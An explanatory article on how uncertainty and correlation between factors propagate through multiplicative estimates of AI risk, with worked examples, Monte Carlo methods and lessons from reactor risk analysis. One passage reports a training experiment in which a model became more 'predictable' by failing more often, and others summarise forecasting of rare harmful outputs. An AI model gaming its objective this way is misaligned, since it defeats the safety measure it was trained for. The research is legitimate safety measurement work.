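# Uncertainty in AI risk estimates built from several factors, and the effect of correlation between the factors

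## What a risk estimate built from factors is

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened. An analyst describes how an accident could come about, estimates how likely each step is, and combines the estimates into one figure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme and describes its later use in nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and waste management. Researchers and regulators have begun to apply it to general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. They usually have no count of past disasters to work from, so they estimate simpler quantities, such as how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task and how many people will ask it to do that task, and multiply them. Each of these quantities is called a factor,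 and the result is called a decomposed estimate. Every factor is uncertain, so the result is uncertain too, and how uncertain it is depends partly on whether the factors tend to be high or low together.

### From a test score to a risk figure

Most published measurements of dangerous AI behaviour give only a test score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of tasks a model passes or fails. This share measures behaviour on the test prompts, not the amount of harm over a period of time, and it is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Harm also may not change in proportion to the score. For example, Yu and colleagues point out that a drop in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not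 necessarily halve users' exposure to harm.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, conclude that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and cannot serve as its output. Decision-makers need to know how likely harm is and how severe it would be. To estimate these, an analyst must also know something about who would misuse the AI model, what they would target and how the misuse would cause damage.

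Wisakanto and colleagues observe that even experienced assessors in mature fields find it hard to put a probability on a whole complex scenario, and that questions about its parts are more manageable. The evidence also comes in separate pieces. Benchmarks bear on what a model can do, usage records on how widely people use it, and court records on what a violation costs. According to Touzet and colleagues, splitting the estimate into factors also shows at which step AI adds most to the danger, and so where to put safeguards first.

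Putting numbers on the factors has a drawback, because readers give too much weight to numbers that look precise, as Touzet and colleagues warn. They distinguish two kinds of error. Estimation error comes from limited data and usually shrinks as data accumulate. Approximation error comes from a model that simplifies the world wrongly, and more data will not remove it. A product with a factor missing has an approximation error, and careful ranges around the remaining factors do not correct it, so it is worth checking what any decomposition leaves out.

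### Three published decompositions

Wisakanto and colleagues give the simplest of the three, a chain of probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability is misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given the misuse)

The words "given that" make each later term a conditional probability, the chance of one step once the previous step has happened. A product of conditional probabilities is correct even when the steps influence one another, but only if the assessor answers the conditional question. Someone who estimates the chance of harm in general, instead of the chance of harm after a misuse, will get the wrong product. The paper calls the formula simplified and tells assessors to consider dependencies between steps and the number of opportunities for each step over the period.

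This chain excludes severity, which assessors rate separately on a six-level scale. They place the likelihood in one of nine bands. The most likely band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the least likely covers everything beyond 1:10¹². The width of a band replaces an explicit statement of uncertainty. This is a reasonable simplification when one team has to cover hundreds of hazards, but it gives no probability distribution to carry from the factors to the result. The first term is also less detailed than the evidence for it, since capability comes in degrees and depends on how much effort goes into eliciting it.

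Yu and colleagues start from the benchmark score and correct it for what users really ask. Their first formula is

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

where the refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines, and prevalence is the share of such requests among real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, the refusal rate was 0.978 on self-harm and 0.951 on hate speech. With prevalences of 5 in 10,000 and 14 in 10,000, the formula gives about 1 unsafe answer per 100,000 queries in the first category and 7 in the second. For violence and extremism, with a refusal rate of 0.806, they report about 1.15 per 100, roughly a thousand times the figure for self-harm. (The prevalences printed for violence and for sexual content appear to have changed places, since the stated results follow only if one swaps them.) Most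 of that thousandfold gap comes from prevalence, about which the benchmark contains no information.

Their second formula goes on to money. It estimates a platform's yearly liability for copyright violations:

expected annual liability = benchmark failure rate × prevalence of relevant adversarial queries × enforcement rate × queries per year × expected loss per enforced case

The worked example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The failure rate is 0.6%, the prevalence about 1%, the enforcement rate about 0.2%, the number of queries 3.6 million a year and the loss about $31,600. The product is of the order of $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues present it as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and two features of the calculation show why. The prevalence is probably too high because they count all queries that look like jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get round a model's safeguards, although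 only some of those would concern copyright. The formula also counts only what the platform would pay, so it leaves out harm that nobody takes to court.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from banking regulation, where supervisors weight a bank's assets by risk to decide how much capital it must hold. His measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, applies to models that AI companies run internally:

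Effective Compute-at-Risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Autonomy is the model's freedom to act relative to the most agentic system in the sector, and reach is the breadth of its deployment relative to the most widely deployed model. Both range from 0 to 1. Mehta offers the product of the three factors as a proxy for "blast radius", or how much a misaligned model could affect. The product doesn't include the probability that the model will misbehave or the amount of harm that would result. Two other metrics cover how thoroughly people have tested the model and how stable its safe behaviour is. Because autonomy and reach are relative, a model's figure can fall when a competitor deploys something more widely, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

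The three results are a probability, a number of dollars per year and a quantity of weighted computation, so they can't be compared with one another. But they share the same arithmetic, so an error of a factor of two in any one term produces an error of a factor of two in the result.

### Capability, elicitation effort and deployment scale

Three factors recur in these estimates, under various names. Capability is how well a model performs a harmful or risk-relevant task at a fixed, stated level of elicitation. Elicitation effort is the work someone puts into getting the model's best performance, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or more computation per attempt. Deployment scale is the number of users, copies or attempts in a given period.

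The first two factors, capability and elicitation, are hard to separate because nobody can observe a capability without eliciting it somehow. A benchmark score already reflects the prompt, the tools and the number of tries that the tester allowed. Wisakanto and colleagues hold that tests can only establish lower bounds on what a model can do and that under-elicitation is probably the norm. An analyst who accepts this will want to multiply the score by a number greater than one, but the right number depends on what the tester did. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts with a plain prompt and in 3% with good tools. The multiplier for good tools is 3 if the analyst starts from the 1% score and 1 if the analyst starts from the 3% score, so the result is 3% either way. Multiplying the 3% score by 3 would count the tools twice and give 9%.

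Deployment scale also depends on how an attempt is defined. There may be 10,000 attempts in a year if each query counts as one, but only 1,000 if an attempt is a working session of ten queries, in which case the success rate has to be per session. Analysts also choose the number of factors. They could divide deployment into users and attempts per user, or add a factor for safeguards. Researchers at the organisation SaferAI have built cyber-risk models with many more than three steps.

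### An example with three factors

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. It concerns one model and one harmful task, and the risk R is the expected number of successes in a year:

R = C × E × D

C is capability, in successes per attempt at a stated basic level of elicitation. E is the multiplier for real users' elicitation effort, and D is deployment scale, in attempts per year. Each central value is a median, so the true value is as likely to lie above it as below. Multiplying them gives R = 0.01 × 3 × 10,000 = 300 successes a year.

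| Factor | Median | Standard deviation (log10 units) | The same as a multiplier | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, capability | 0.01 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.0032 to 0.031 |
| E, elicitation effort | 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 to 6.4 |
| D, deployment scale | 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2,200 to 45,500 |

A range is an interval for an uncertain quantity. Its nominal level, here 90%, is how often the person stating it expects such intervals to contain the true value. The standard deviations measure spread on a log10 scale, where one unit is a factor of ten and 0.3 units is about a factor of two. This scale suits factors whose estimates could be too high or too low by a multiple. The logarithm of each factor is assumed to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and each range in the table extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the median. The ranges are lopsided on an ordinary scale, where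 the range for D extends from 7,800 below the median to 35,500 above it.

The $31,600 loss in the copyright calculation is a mean on the logarithmic scale. For a skewed quantity, this is lower than the ordinary average, which is what an expected loss requires. Yu and colleagues give about $2.9 million as the loss two standard deviations higher. If the logarithms of the losses followed a bell curve, the ordinary average would be about thirteen times the $31,600 they used.

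The multiplier E is also limited, because C × E is a success rate and cannot exceed 1. The medians multiply to 0.03, well below 1. But if a model already succeeded half the time, a multiplier of 3 would give an impossible success rate of 1.5, and an analyst would need a different formula.

### Uncertainty about a quantity and variation in outcomes

The ranges in the table reflect incomplete knowledge, which risk analysts call epistemic uncertainty. There is a true number of attempts per year, but the analyst does not know it. Touzet and colleagues think most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is of this kind. They attribute it to scarce historical data, outsiders' limited access to models, and training methods that leave even developers without a blueprint of how a model works.

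R here always means the expected number, and its range describes what the analyst does not know about that number, not chance variation in outcomes. Suppose an analyst knew that the success rate was 0.03 and that there would be 10,000 attempts, each succeeding or failing independently. The expected number would be exactly 300, but the actual count would vary from year to year, falling between about 272 and 328 in nine years out of ten. More research on the model would not narrow that interval. Chance variation hardly matters in this example, because uncertainty about D alone moves R between 66 and 1,365. For rare events, it can matter more than uncertainty about the factors. The copyright figures imply about 0.43 enforced cases a year, so even with perfect knowledge of every factor, roughly two years in three would pass without a case.

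Correlation is the tendency of two quantities to move together. Its usual measure runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if one quantity is usually high when the other is high, negative if one is usually high when the other is low, and zero if there is no straight-line tendency either way. In the example, a positive correlation between C and E would mean that when the true capability is above 0.01, the true multiplier is usually above 3 as well, which would widen the range for R.

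### Why the range matters

Regulators and companies compare risk estimates with thresholds, and the central estimate can fall on one side of a threshold while much of the range falls on the other. In a hypothetical case from Mehta, a model has a training compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an autonomy of 0.70 (interval 0.55 to 0.85) and a reach of 0.15 (interval 0.10 to 0.25). The central values multiply to 3.15 × 10²⁵, below an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier of controls. The upper ends multiply to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above it. Mehta uses the upper figure so that a company that discloses little, and so leaves wide intervals, faces stricter controls. But he gives no nominal level for the intervals, and his rule does not account for correlation between autonomy and reach, which affects how likely both are to be at their upper ends at the same time.

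The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, has a *Safety & Security Chapter* that applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. It may be qualitative, so a rating of "moderate" can be enough. Numerical ranges are optional, although one of the chapter's examples is a matrix of the form "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage".

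The chapter also requires signatories' tests to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario, which gives some guidance on what level of E to aim for. It lists the number of users among the possible sources of risk. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The risk tiers they use for this decision must refer to capabilities and may also include risk estimates.

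*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a lack of specific guidance on how to present these estimates in a way that is useful for decisions and faithful to the uncertainty. The European Commission requires "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods" but does not prescribe how to combine the ranges of several factors into a range for their product.

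## How uncertainty passes through a calculation when factors are independent

Factors are independent if learning the true value of one would not change what the analyst believes about the others. If the three factors in the example R = C × E × D are independent, multiplying the lower ends of their 90% ranges together, and then the upper ends, gives an interval that is far too wide to be a 90% range for R. Mehta's upper figure for Effective Compute-at-Risk comes from the same kind of calculation. The chance that all three factors lie above their upper ends is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, and the resulting interval of 10 to 9,100 successes a year contains R with a probability of about 99.4%.

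### Adding the variances

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log R = log C + log E + log D

Suppose the three log factors deviate from their central values by x, y and z. Then log R deviates by x + y + z, and the square of this is x² + y² + z² + 2xy + 2xz + 2yz. The variance of log R is the average of this square over all the values the factors might have. The first three terms average to the variances of the log factors. The other three average to zero, because under independence a high x comes with high and low values of y in the same proportions as a low x does. (With correlated factors they don't vanish, and statisticians call them covariance terms.) For the example:

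variance of log R = 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.29

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.54. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.89 log10 units, to either side of the median, which is a factor of about 7.7. The range for R is therefore 39 to 2,300 successes a year.

Hoffman and Hammonds (1992), in *An Introductory Guide to Uncertainty Analysis in Environmental and Health Risk Assessment*, apply the rule to mercury in fish. Their hazard index is the mercury concentration times the daily intake of fish, divided by body mass and by a reference dose that regulators regard as safe. Dividing by a factor subtracts its logarithm, but the variances still add, because uncertainty about a divisor affects the result as much as uncertainty about a multiplier. The variances of the natural logarithms sum to 0.21 + 0.29 + 0.04 + 0.41 = 0.95, and the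 index has a median of 0.09 and a 90% range of 0.02 to 0.45. Only one of the four distributions was lognormal (a bell curve on the logarithmic scale), but a simulation with the actual shapes gave almost the same range, 0.017 to 0.417, because the logarithm of a product tends towards a bell curve as the number of factors grows.

The variances also show how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. In the three-factor example, D supplies 55% of the total variance, C 31% and E 14%. If better studies of how people prompt the model halved the standard deviation of E, its variance would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 and the total from 0.29 to 0.26. The range would narrow only from a factor of 7.7 to a factor of 6.9 on either side, and even perfect knowledge of E would leave a factor of 6.6. Halving the standard deviation of D instead would narrow the range to a factor of 4.8. An analyst with a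 limited budget should therefore look for usage data before studying elicitation.

Choosing a cautious value for every factor can even put risks in the wrong order. In another example from Hoffman and Hammonds, a calculation with single values gave a hazard index of 2.33 for contaminated soil and 0.94 for contaminated fish. A simulation with full distributions gave 95% upper limits of 0.72 for soil and 1.20 for fish. The single-value result for soil was high mainly because it used the lowest reference dose in a range that spanned a factor of 100.

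### Mean and median

The median of R is 300, but its mean is about 650, because the distribution of R is lopsided on an ordinary scale, like those of its factors. For instance, 30 and 3,000 are equally far from 300 on the logarithmic scale, but their average is 1,515. For a lognormal quantity,

mean = median × exp(s² / 2)

where s is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. Here s is 0.54 × 2.303 = 1.24, and the ratio is about 2.2.

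R is already an average over chance for given values of the factors, and the mean of 650 also averages over the analyst's uncertainty about those values. The mean is the right summary for costs. If each success did $1,000 of damage, the expected damage would be about $650,000 a year, and multiplying the median by $1,000 would give less than half of that. The means for several models can also be added to get the mean of their total, which generally doesn't work with medians.

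The median is a better guide to where the true value probably lies, because R has a 73% chance of being below its mean. The mean is also less robust, because the highest tenth of the distribution contributes nearly half of it and analysts usually know least about the tails.

### Monte Carlo propagation

The variance rule gives an exact range only for a product of lognormal factors. For other shapes and formulas, analysts use Monte Carlo propagation. A computer draws one value at random from each factor's distribution, calculates R from these values, stores the result and starts again. Three runs might look like this:

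| Run | C | E | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 2.2 | 6,100 | 188 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 4.1 | 31,000 | 763 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 3.3 | 14,500 | 1,005 |

After many thousands of runs, the analyst sorts the results. The 90% range goes from the value with 5% of the results below it to the value with 5% above it. In this example, those values approach 39 and 2,300. The probability of more than 1,000 successes a year is about 17%, the share of results above 1,000. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, takes two tail measures from finance. Value at Risk is a level that the outcome stays below with a stated probability, and Expected Shortfall is the average outcome in the cases beyond it. At 95%, Value at Risk here is 2,300 and Expected Shortfall is about 4,400.

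*Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 1997) advises analysts to use more runs than they think necessary and to check that the tails of the result have stopped changing. With 500 runs, the estimated 95th percentile of R would typically be wrong by about 12%, and with 10,000 runs by less than 3%. Latin hypercube sampling needs fewer runs because it divides each distribution into equally probable slices and draws once from each. Extra runs reduce simulation noise but do not narrow the range for R, which depends on what the analyst knows about the factors.

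*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI carries uncertainty through its cyber-risk models. The factors are the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage per successful attack. Each probability has a Beta distribution, a curve confined to values between 0 and 1, which is fitted to experts' answers. All the randomness in the simulation represents uncertainty about the factors. Because the estimates are of average values, Murray and colleagues expect the method to understate the total risk when damage has a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme cases cause much of the harm. They recommend modelling such tails separately.

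### Separating uncertainty from chance variation

A two-level simulation has one loop inside another. The outer loop draws a value for each quantity that is fixed but unknown. The inner loop holds those values constant and simulates what varies by chance or from person to person. Each pass of the outer loop produces a distribution of outcomes, and the differences between these distributions show how much the analyst's ignorance affects the result. Murray and colleagues mention this as a possible extension of their method but leave it out for simplicity.

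*The mc2d package*, a statistical software manual by Pouillot, Delignette-Muller and colleagues, illustrates two-level simulation with invented data on young children who eat contaminated beef. Portion size and cooking differ from child to child, so they belong in the inner loop. The concentration of bacteria in the batch and the chance r that a single bacterium causes illness are unknown but the same for everyone, so they belong in the outer loop. A one-level simulation with fixed values for these two unknowns gives an average risk of about 5%. The two-level version gives 4.6%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 7.9%.

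Chance variation is small in the three-factor example, but it would matter more if the median number of attempts were 100 instead of 10,000. R would then have a median of 3 and a 90% range of 0.39 to 23. About 5% of years would pass without any success if R were at its median, compared with 68% at the lower end of the range and almost none at the upper end. A simulation that mixed chance variation with uncertainty about the factors would give a single figure, 17%. Readers could not tell from that figure that better knowledge of the factors might move the answer close to zero or up to two thirds.

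The outer loop can be short if each inner simulation takes a long time to run. Hoffman and Hammonds recommend 59 random draws for a 95% upper limit. The probability that all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so the highest of them is at or above that percentile about 95% of the time.

### Where multiplication fails

In some simulation runs, the success rate C × E exceeds its limit of 1. This happens in only about one run in 100,000 in the example, but it would happen in about 45% of runs if the median of C were 0.3 and the standard deviations stayed the same. Resetting those runs to 1 would introduce an unintended assumption that guaranteed success is the most common single outcome.

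It is better to apply the multiplier to the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 0.3 has odds of 0.43. Three times that is 1.29, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.56. The two methods agree closely for small probabilities. For example, a rate of 0.01 becomes 0.029 instead of 0.030. With this method, the analyst has to estimate E as a multiplier of odds. Alternatively, the analyst can drop the multiplier and directly estimate the success rate at the realistic level of elicitation, using a distribution confined to values between 0 and 1.

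Multiplication also fails when the question is whether something will happen at all. If each use of a model fails with probability p, a single use passes without failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent uses all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Hence

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a million uses:

| p | Expected number of failures, np | Chance of at least one failure |
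|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 1.00 |

For n independent queries that each have failure probability p, the product np closely approximates the chance of at least one failure when np is small. As np grows, it overstates that chance, which levels off towards 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million queries a day, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. They rightly say the model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but they also approximate the chance of at least one by np = 1. The correct chance is 0.63, so more than a third of days would pass without a failure.

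All uses of one model share the same unknown p, so a simulation has to draw p once per run and apply it to every use. If the analyst considers the three values in the table equally likely, the chance of at least one failure is the average of the last column, 0.58. Averaging the three values of p first and then applying the formula would give 0.98. A simulation that drew a new p for every use would also give 0.98, because high and low values would average out within each run, although the real model has a single rate. Because p is shared, past uses also provide evidence about future ones. If the first million uses passed without a failure, the highest value of p would be almost ruled out, and the chance of a failure in the next million would fall from 0.58 to 0.25.

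### Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

Queries differ in how likely they are to produce a failure, so p in the formula is an average over the whole mix of queries. A few unusual queries may account for most of that average, and a small evaluation may include none of them. A single answer per query is also weak evidence. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took one answer to each request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one request rose from about one in a million to 0.19 in the worst of 25 innocent rewordings.

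Because sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, Angell and colleagues draw answers from a version of the model that they altered to misbehave more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Deployment will bring many more queries than an evaluator has. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small evaluation to forecast the highest failure probability among a much larger number, n, of future queries. They first measure the failure probability p of each evaluation query and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, the share of queries expected to score at least that high. The top score among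 1,000 queries, for example, has a rarity of about one in 1,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points should lie near a straight line for many distributions. Extending the line to a rarity of one in n gives the forecast. Drawing failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ from the observed scores and the extended line also gives the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

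The main test used machine-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they went from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A bell curve fitted to all the scores was too low in 72%, so the shape of the middle of a distribution is a poor guide to its tail. For most of these tests, "failure" meant producing one specific harmful sentence, whose exact probability takes little compute to calculate.

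Jones and colleagues give no ranges around their forecasts, so anyone who uses such a forecast as a factor has to add one. On the log10 scale, 72% of the errors were within one unit. If the errors followed a bell curve on that scale, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 and their variance about 0.86, three times the total variance of the three-factor example. The real errors averaged 1.7 units, a factor of 50, so they have a heavier tail than the bell curve. Jones and colleagues also tested at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries and assumed that future queries would be of the same kind.

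*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies three sources of error in the forecast. The first is noise in the highest evaluation scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second is curvature in the true tail, which can push the forecast either way. The third is a rare kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the evaluation, which makes the forecast too low. On toxic prompts from real users, with failure defined as a reply that begins with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. This is more worrying than the 34% in the earlier study, where a single prompt generated all the queries for each substance.

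To fix this, they change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. A model can also become predictable by failing more often. In an early version without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only training signals that would lower an input's risk.

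In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Each evaluation set had 44 prompts and each simulated deployment had 891. The most dangerous kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the total, so most evaluation sets contained none. The new training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, or the error itself nearly 8-fold, for passwords that Schwarzer and Niekum had kept out of training. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error less than 6-fold, although it lowered the highest failure probability about as much as the new training did. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps. The new training reduced the squared error 14-fold, no better than training the agent to perform well (15-fold), but it did better once both had a statistical correction (52-fold against 26-fold). A gentler version of the new training reduced the squared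 error about threefold on the toxic prompts.

The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. The simulated deployments in their two main experiments were only about 20 times as large as the evaluations. But the example they use to motivate the problem has an evaluation of a million prompts and a deployment of ten billion, which is 10,000 times as large.

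## How correlation changes the result

The range of 39 to 2,300 successes a year holds only if the three factors are independent. An analyst who doubts their independence has to first specify the kind of correlation, because people use the word for a pattern across many models, a link between the errors in one model's estimates, or a link between events in a chain.

### Three meanings of correlation

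Factors are correlated across models when models that are high on one factor tend to be high, or low, on another. This correlation affects totals even when every factor is known exactly. Leaving elicitation aside, suppose one model succeeds in 1% of 10,000 attempts a year and another succeeds in 3% of 30,000. Together they produce 100 + 900 = 1,000 successes. An analyst who multiplied the average success rate of 2% by the 40,000 attempts would get only 800. If the weaker model made the 30,000 attempts and the stronger one made the 10,000, the true total would be 600, but the analyst would still get 800.

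Errors are correlated when the estimates of several factors for the same model tend to be wrong in related ways. For example, if C is higher than its estimate, D may well be higher than its estimate too. R concerns a single model, so this is the correlation that affects its range.

Events depend on one another when one happening changes the chance of another. An attacker who has completed one step of an attack is probably more skilled than average and so more likely to complete the next. The steps can depend on one another in this way even if the analyst knows the probability of each one exactly.

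The difference between these meanings matters when an analyst knows one factor exactly. Suppose that more capable models attract more users, so that C and D rise together across models, and that a company counts exactly 10,000 attempts on its model in its own logs. The error in D is then zero, so covariance between C and D adds nothing to the range for R, however strongly they are correlated across models. If C and E are independent, the 90% range for R extends a factor of 3.9 to either side of the median. The analyst could still use the pattern across models to move or narrow the range for C, since heavy use would suggest a capable model.

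Before a model's release there may be no logs or tests, so the analyst can only guess C and D from earlier models. The errors in the two guesses then have the same correlation as C and D have across models. Imprecise measurements leave a weaker correlation. For example, suppose that across models the logarithms of C and D each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the analyst measures both for one model, with independent measurement errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation in the remaining uncertainty is about 0.33, assuming normal distributions throughout.

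The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also separates correlated error from dependence between events in its guidance NUREG-1855 (2017). Reactor analysts often use one set of data to estimate the failure rate of every pump of the same type in a plant, so if the estimate is too low for one pump, it is probably too low for all of them. The NRC calls this a state-of-knowledge correlation. In a common-cause failure, by contrast, several pumps break down together for a shared reason. The NRC warns that accounting for one of these correlations does not account for the other.

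In *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) call dependence between events "lower-level" and dependence between uncertain probabilities "upper-level". They observe that analysts generally assume independence at the upper level, and their calculations show that this assumption can affect the result as much as the correlation between events does.

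### Covariance in a product

For independent factors, the terms 2xy, 2xz and 2yz averaged to zero. With correlated errors, the average of xy is the covariance of the two log factors, which equals their correlation times both standard deviations. Writing s for a standard deviation and ρ for a correlation:

variance of log R = s_C² + s_E² + s_D² + 2(ρ_CE s_C s_E + ρ_CD s_C s_D + ρ_ED s_E s_D)

If all three correlations are 0.5, the variance is

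0.29 + 2 × 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.29 + 0.26 = 0.55

The table gives the results for four cases, assuming that the three logarithms jointly follow a bell curve.

| Correlation of the log errors | Variance of log R | Factor either side of the median | 90% range | Mean ÷ median | Chance of more than 3,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.29 | 7.7 | 39 to 2,300 | 2.2 | 3% |
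| All 0.5 | 0.55 | 16.6 | 18 to 5,000 | 4.3 | 9% |
| All 1 | 0.81 | 30 | 10 to 9,100 | 8.6 | 13% |
| C and D −0.5, others 0 | 0.17 | 4.8 | 63 to 1,400 | 1.6 | 0.8% |

When every correlation is 1, the standard deviations add up to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9. All three factors then reach the upper ends of their ranges together. Multiplying the ends, which gave far too wide an interval under independence, now gives the correct one.

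The median is 300 in all four cases. Correlation changes how often the deviations x, y and z reinforce or cancel one another, but their sum is still as likely to be positive as negative. The mean grows with the spread, from about 650 under independence to about 1,300 with correlations of 0.5, and an analyst who reports only the median would miss this increase.

Correlation has the largest effect when both factors are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.5 between C and E alone would widen the range to a factor of 9.4 on either side, while the same correlation between C and D alone would widen it to 11.3.

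The number of factors matters as well. If n log factors have the same standard deviation s and every pair has the correlation ρ,

variance of log R = n s² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With three factors, s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the range is a factor of 10 on either side, compared with 7 under independence. With ten factors and the same s and ρ, it is a factor of about 410, compared with 36. A weak correlation that hardly matters in a short formula can dominate the uncertainty in a long one, because three factors form only three pairs, while ten form 45.

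The same formula limits how negative the correlations can be. Variance cannot be negative, so a correlation shared by every pair of n factors cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three factors and −0.11 for ten. When there are many factors, the errors in every pair can therefore share a strong correlation only if it is positive.

### Shared knowledge in reactor risk

In *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan pointed out that reactor analysts were treating their uncertainties about the failure rates of identical components as independent, even though they had estimated all the rates from the same information.

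Choi (2018), in *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution*, illustrates the point with two identical valves in a system that fails only if neither opens. Both valves have the same unknown failure probability X and fail independently once X is fixed, so the system fails with probability X². Treating the two estimates as independent replaces X² with X₁ × X₂, which has a lower mean. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. Its mean is 0.02, so the independent calculation gives a mean system failure probability of 0.02² = 0.0004. The correct mean is 0.0005, a quarter higher, because X² is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0009. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst has to draw X once per run and use it for both valves. The same applies to the failure probability p that all uses of one model share.

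For a lognormal X, the mean of X² is exp(s²) times the square of the mean of X, where s is the standard deviation of ln X. This factor is about 1.6 if the 95th percentile of X is three times the median, and about 7 if it is ten times the median.

The effect on a whole plant's total risk depends on how much of that risk comes from such pairs. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the electricity industry's research institute, gives limits for keeping the change in the total below 10%. The pairs can contribute up to about 18% of the total when the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median is 3, but only about 2% when the ratio is 10. For sets of three components that all have to fail, the limit is about 3% even when the ratio is 3.

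Choi also tested a full reactor model, which added up 24,083 combinations of failures that could damage the core. About 15% of them contained correlated estimates. Accounting for the correlation raised the mean frequency of core damage by 0.9%, from 1.093 to 1.103 per million years. This increase was smaller than the 1.2% standard deviation across repeated simulations of 100,000 runs each.

Such a small effect should not reassure someone with a decomposed estimate of AI risk. In the reactor model, thousands of combinations have no correlated estimates, and they dilute the effect of those that do. The formula R = C × E × D has only one product, so an error shared by its factors affects the whole result.

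Environmental risk analysts debated the same problem in the 1990s. In *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992) asked when an analyst can safely ignore correlations, which are often hard to specify, and derived expressions for normal and lognormal inputs. An analyst can check whether correlations matter by comparing the covariance terms in the variance formula with the sum of the variances. In the three-factor example, a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of factors would add 0.052 to the sum of the variances, 0.29, and widen the range from a factor of 7.7 to a factor of 9.2.

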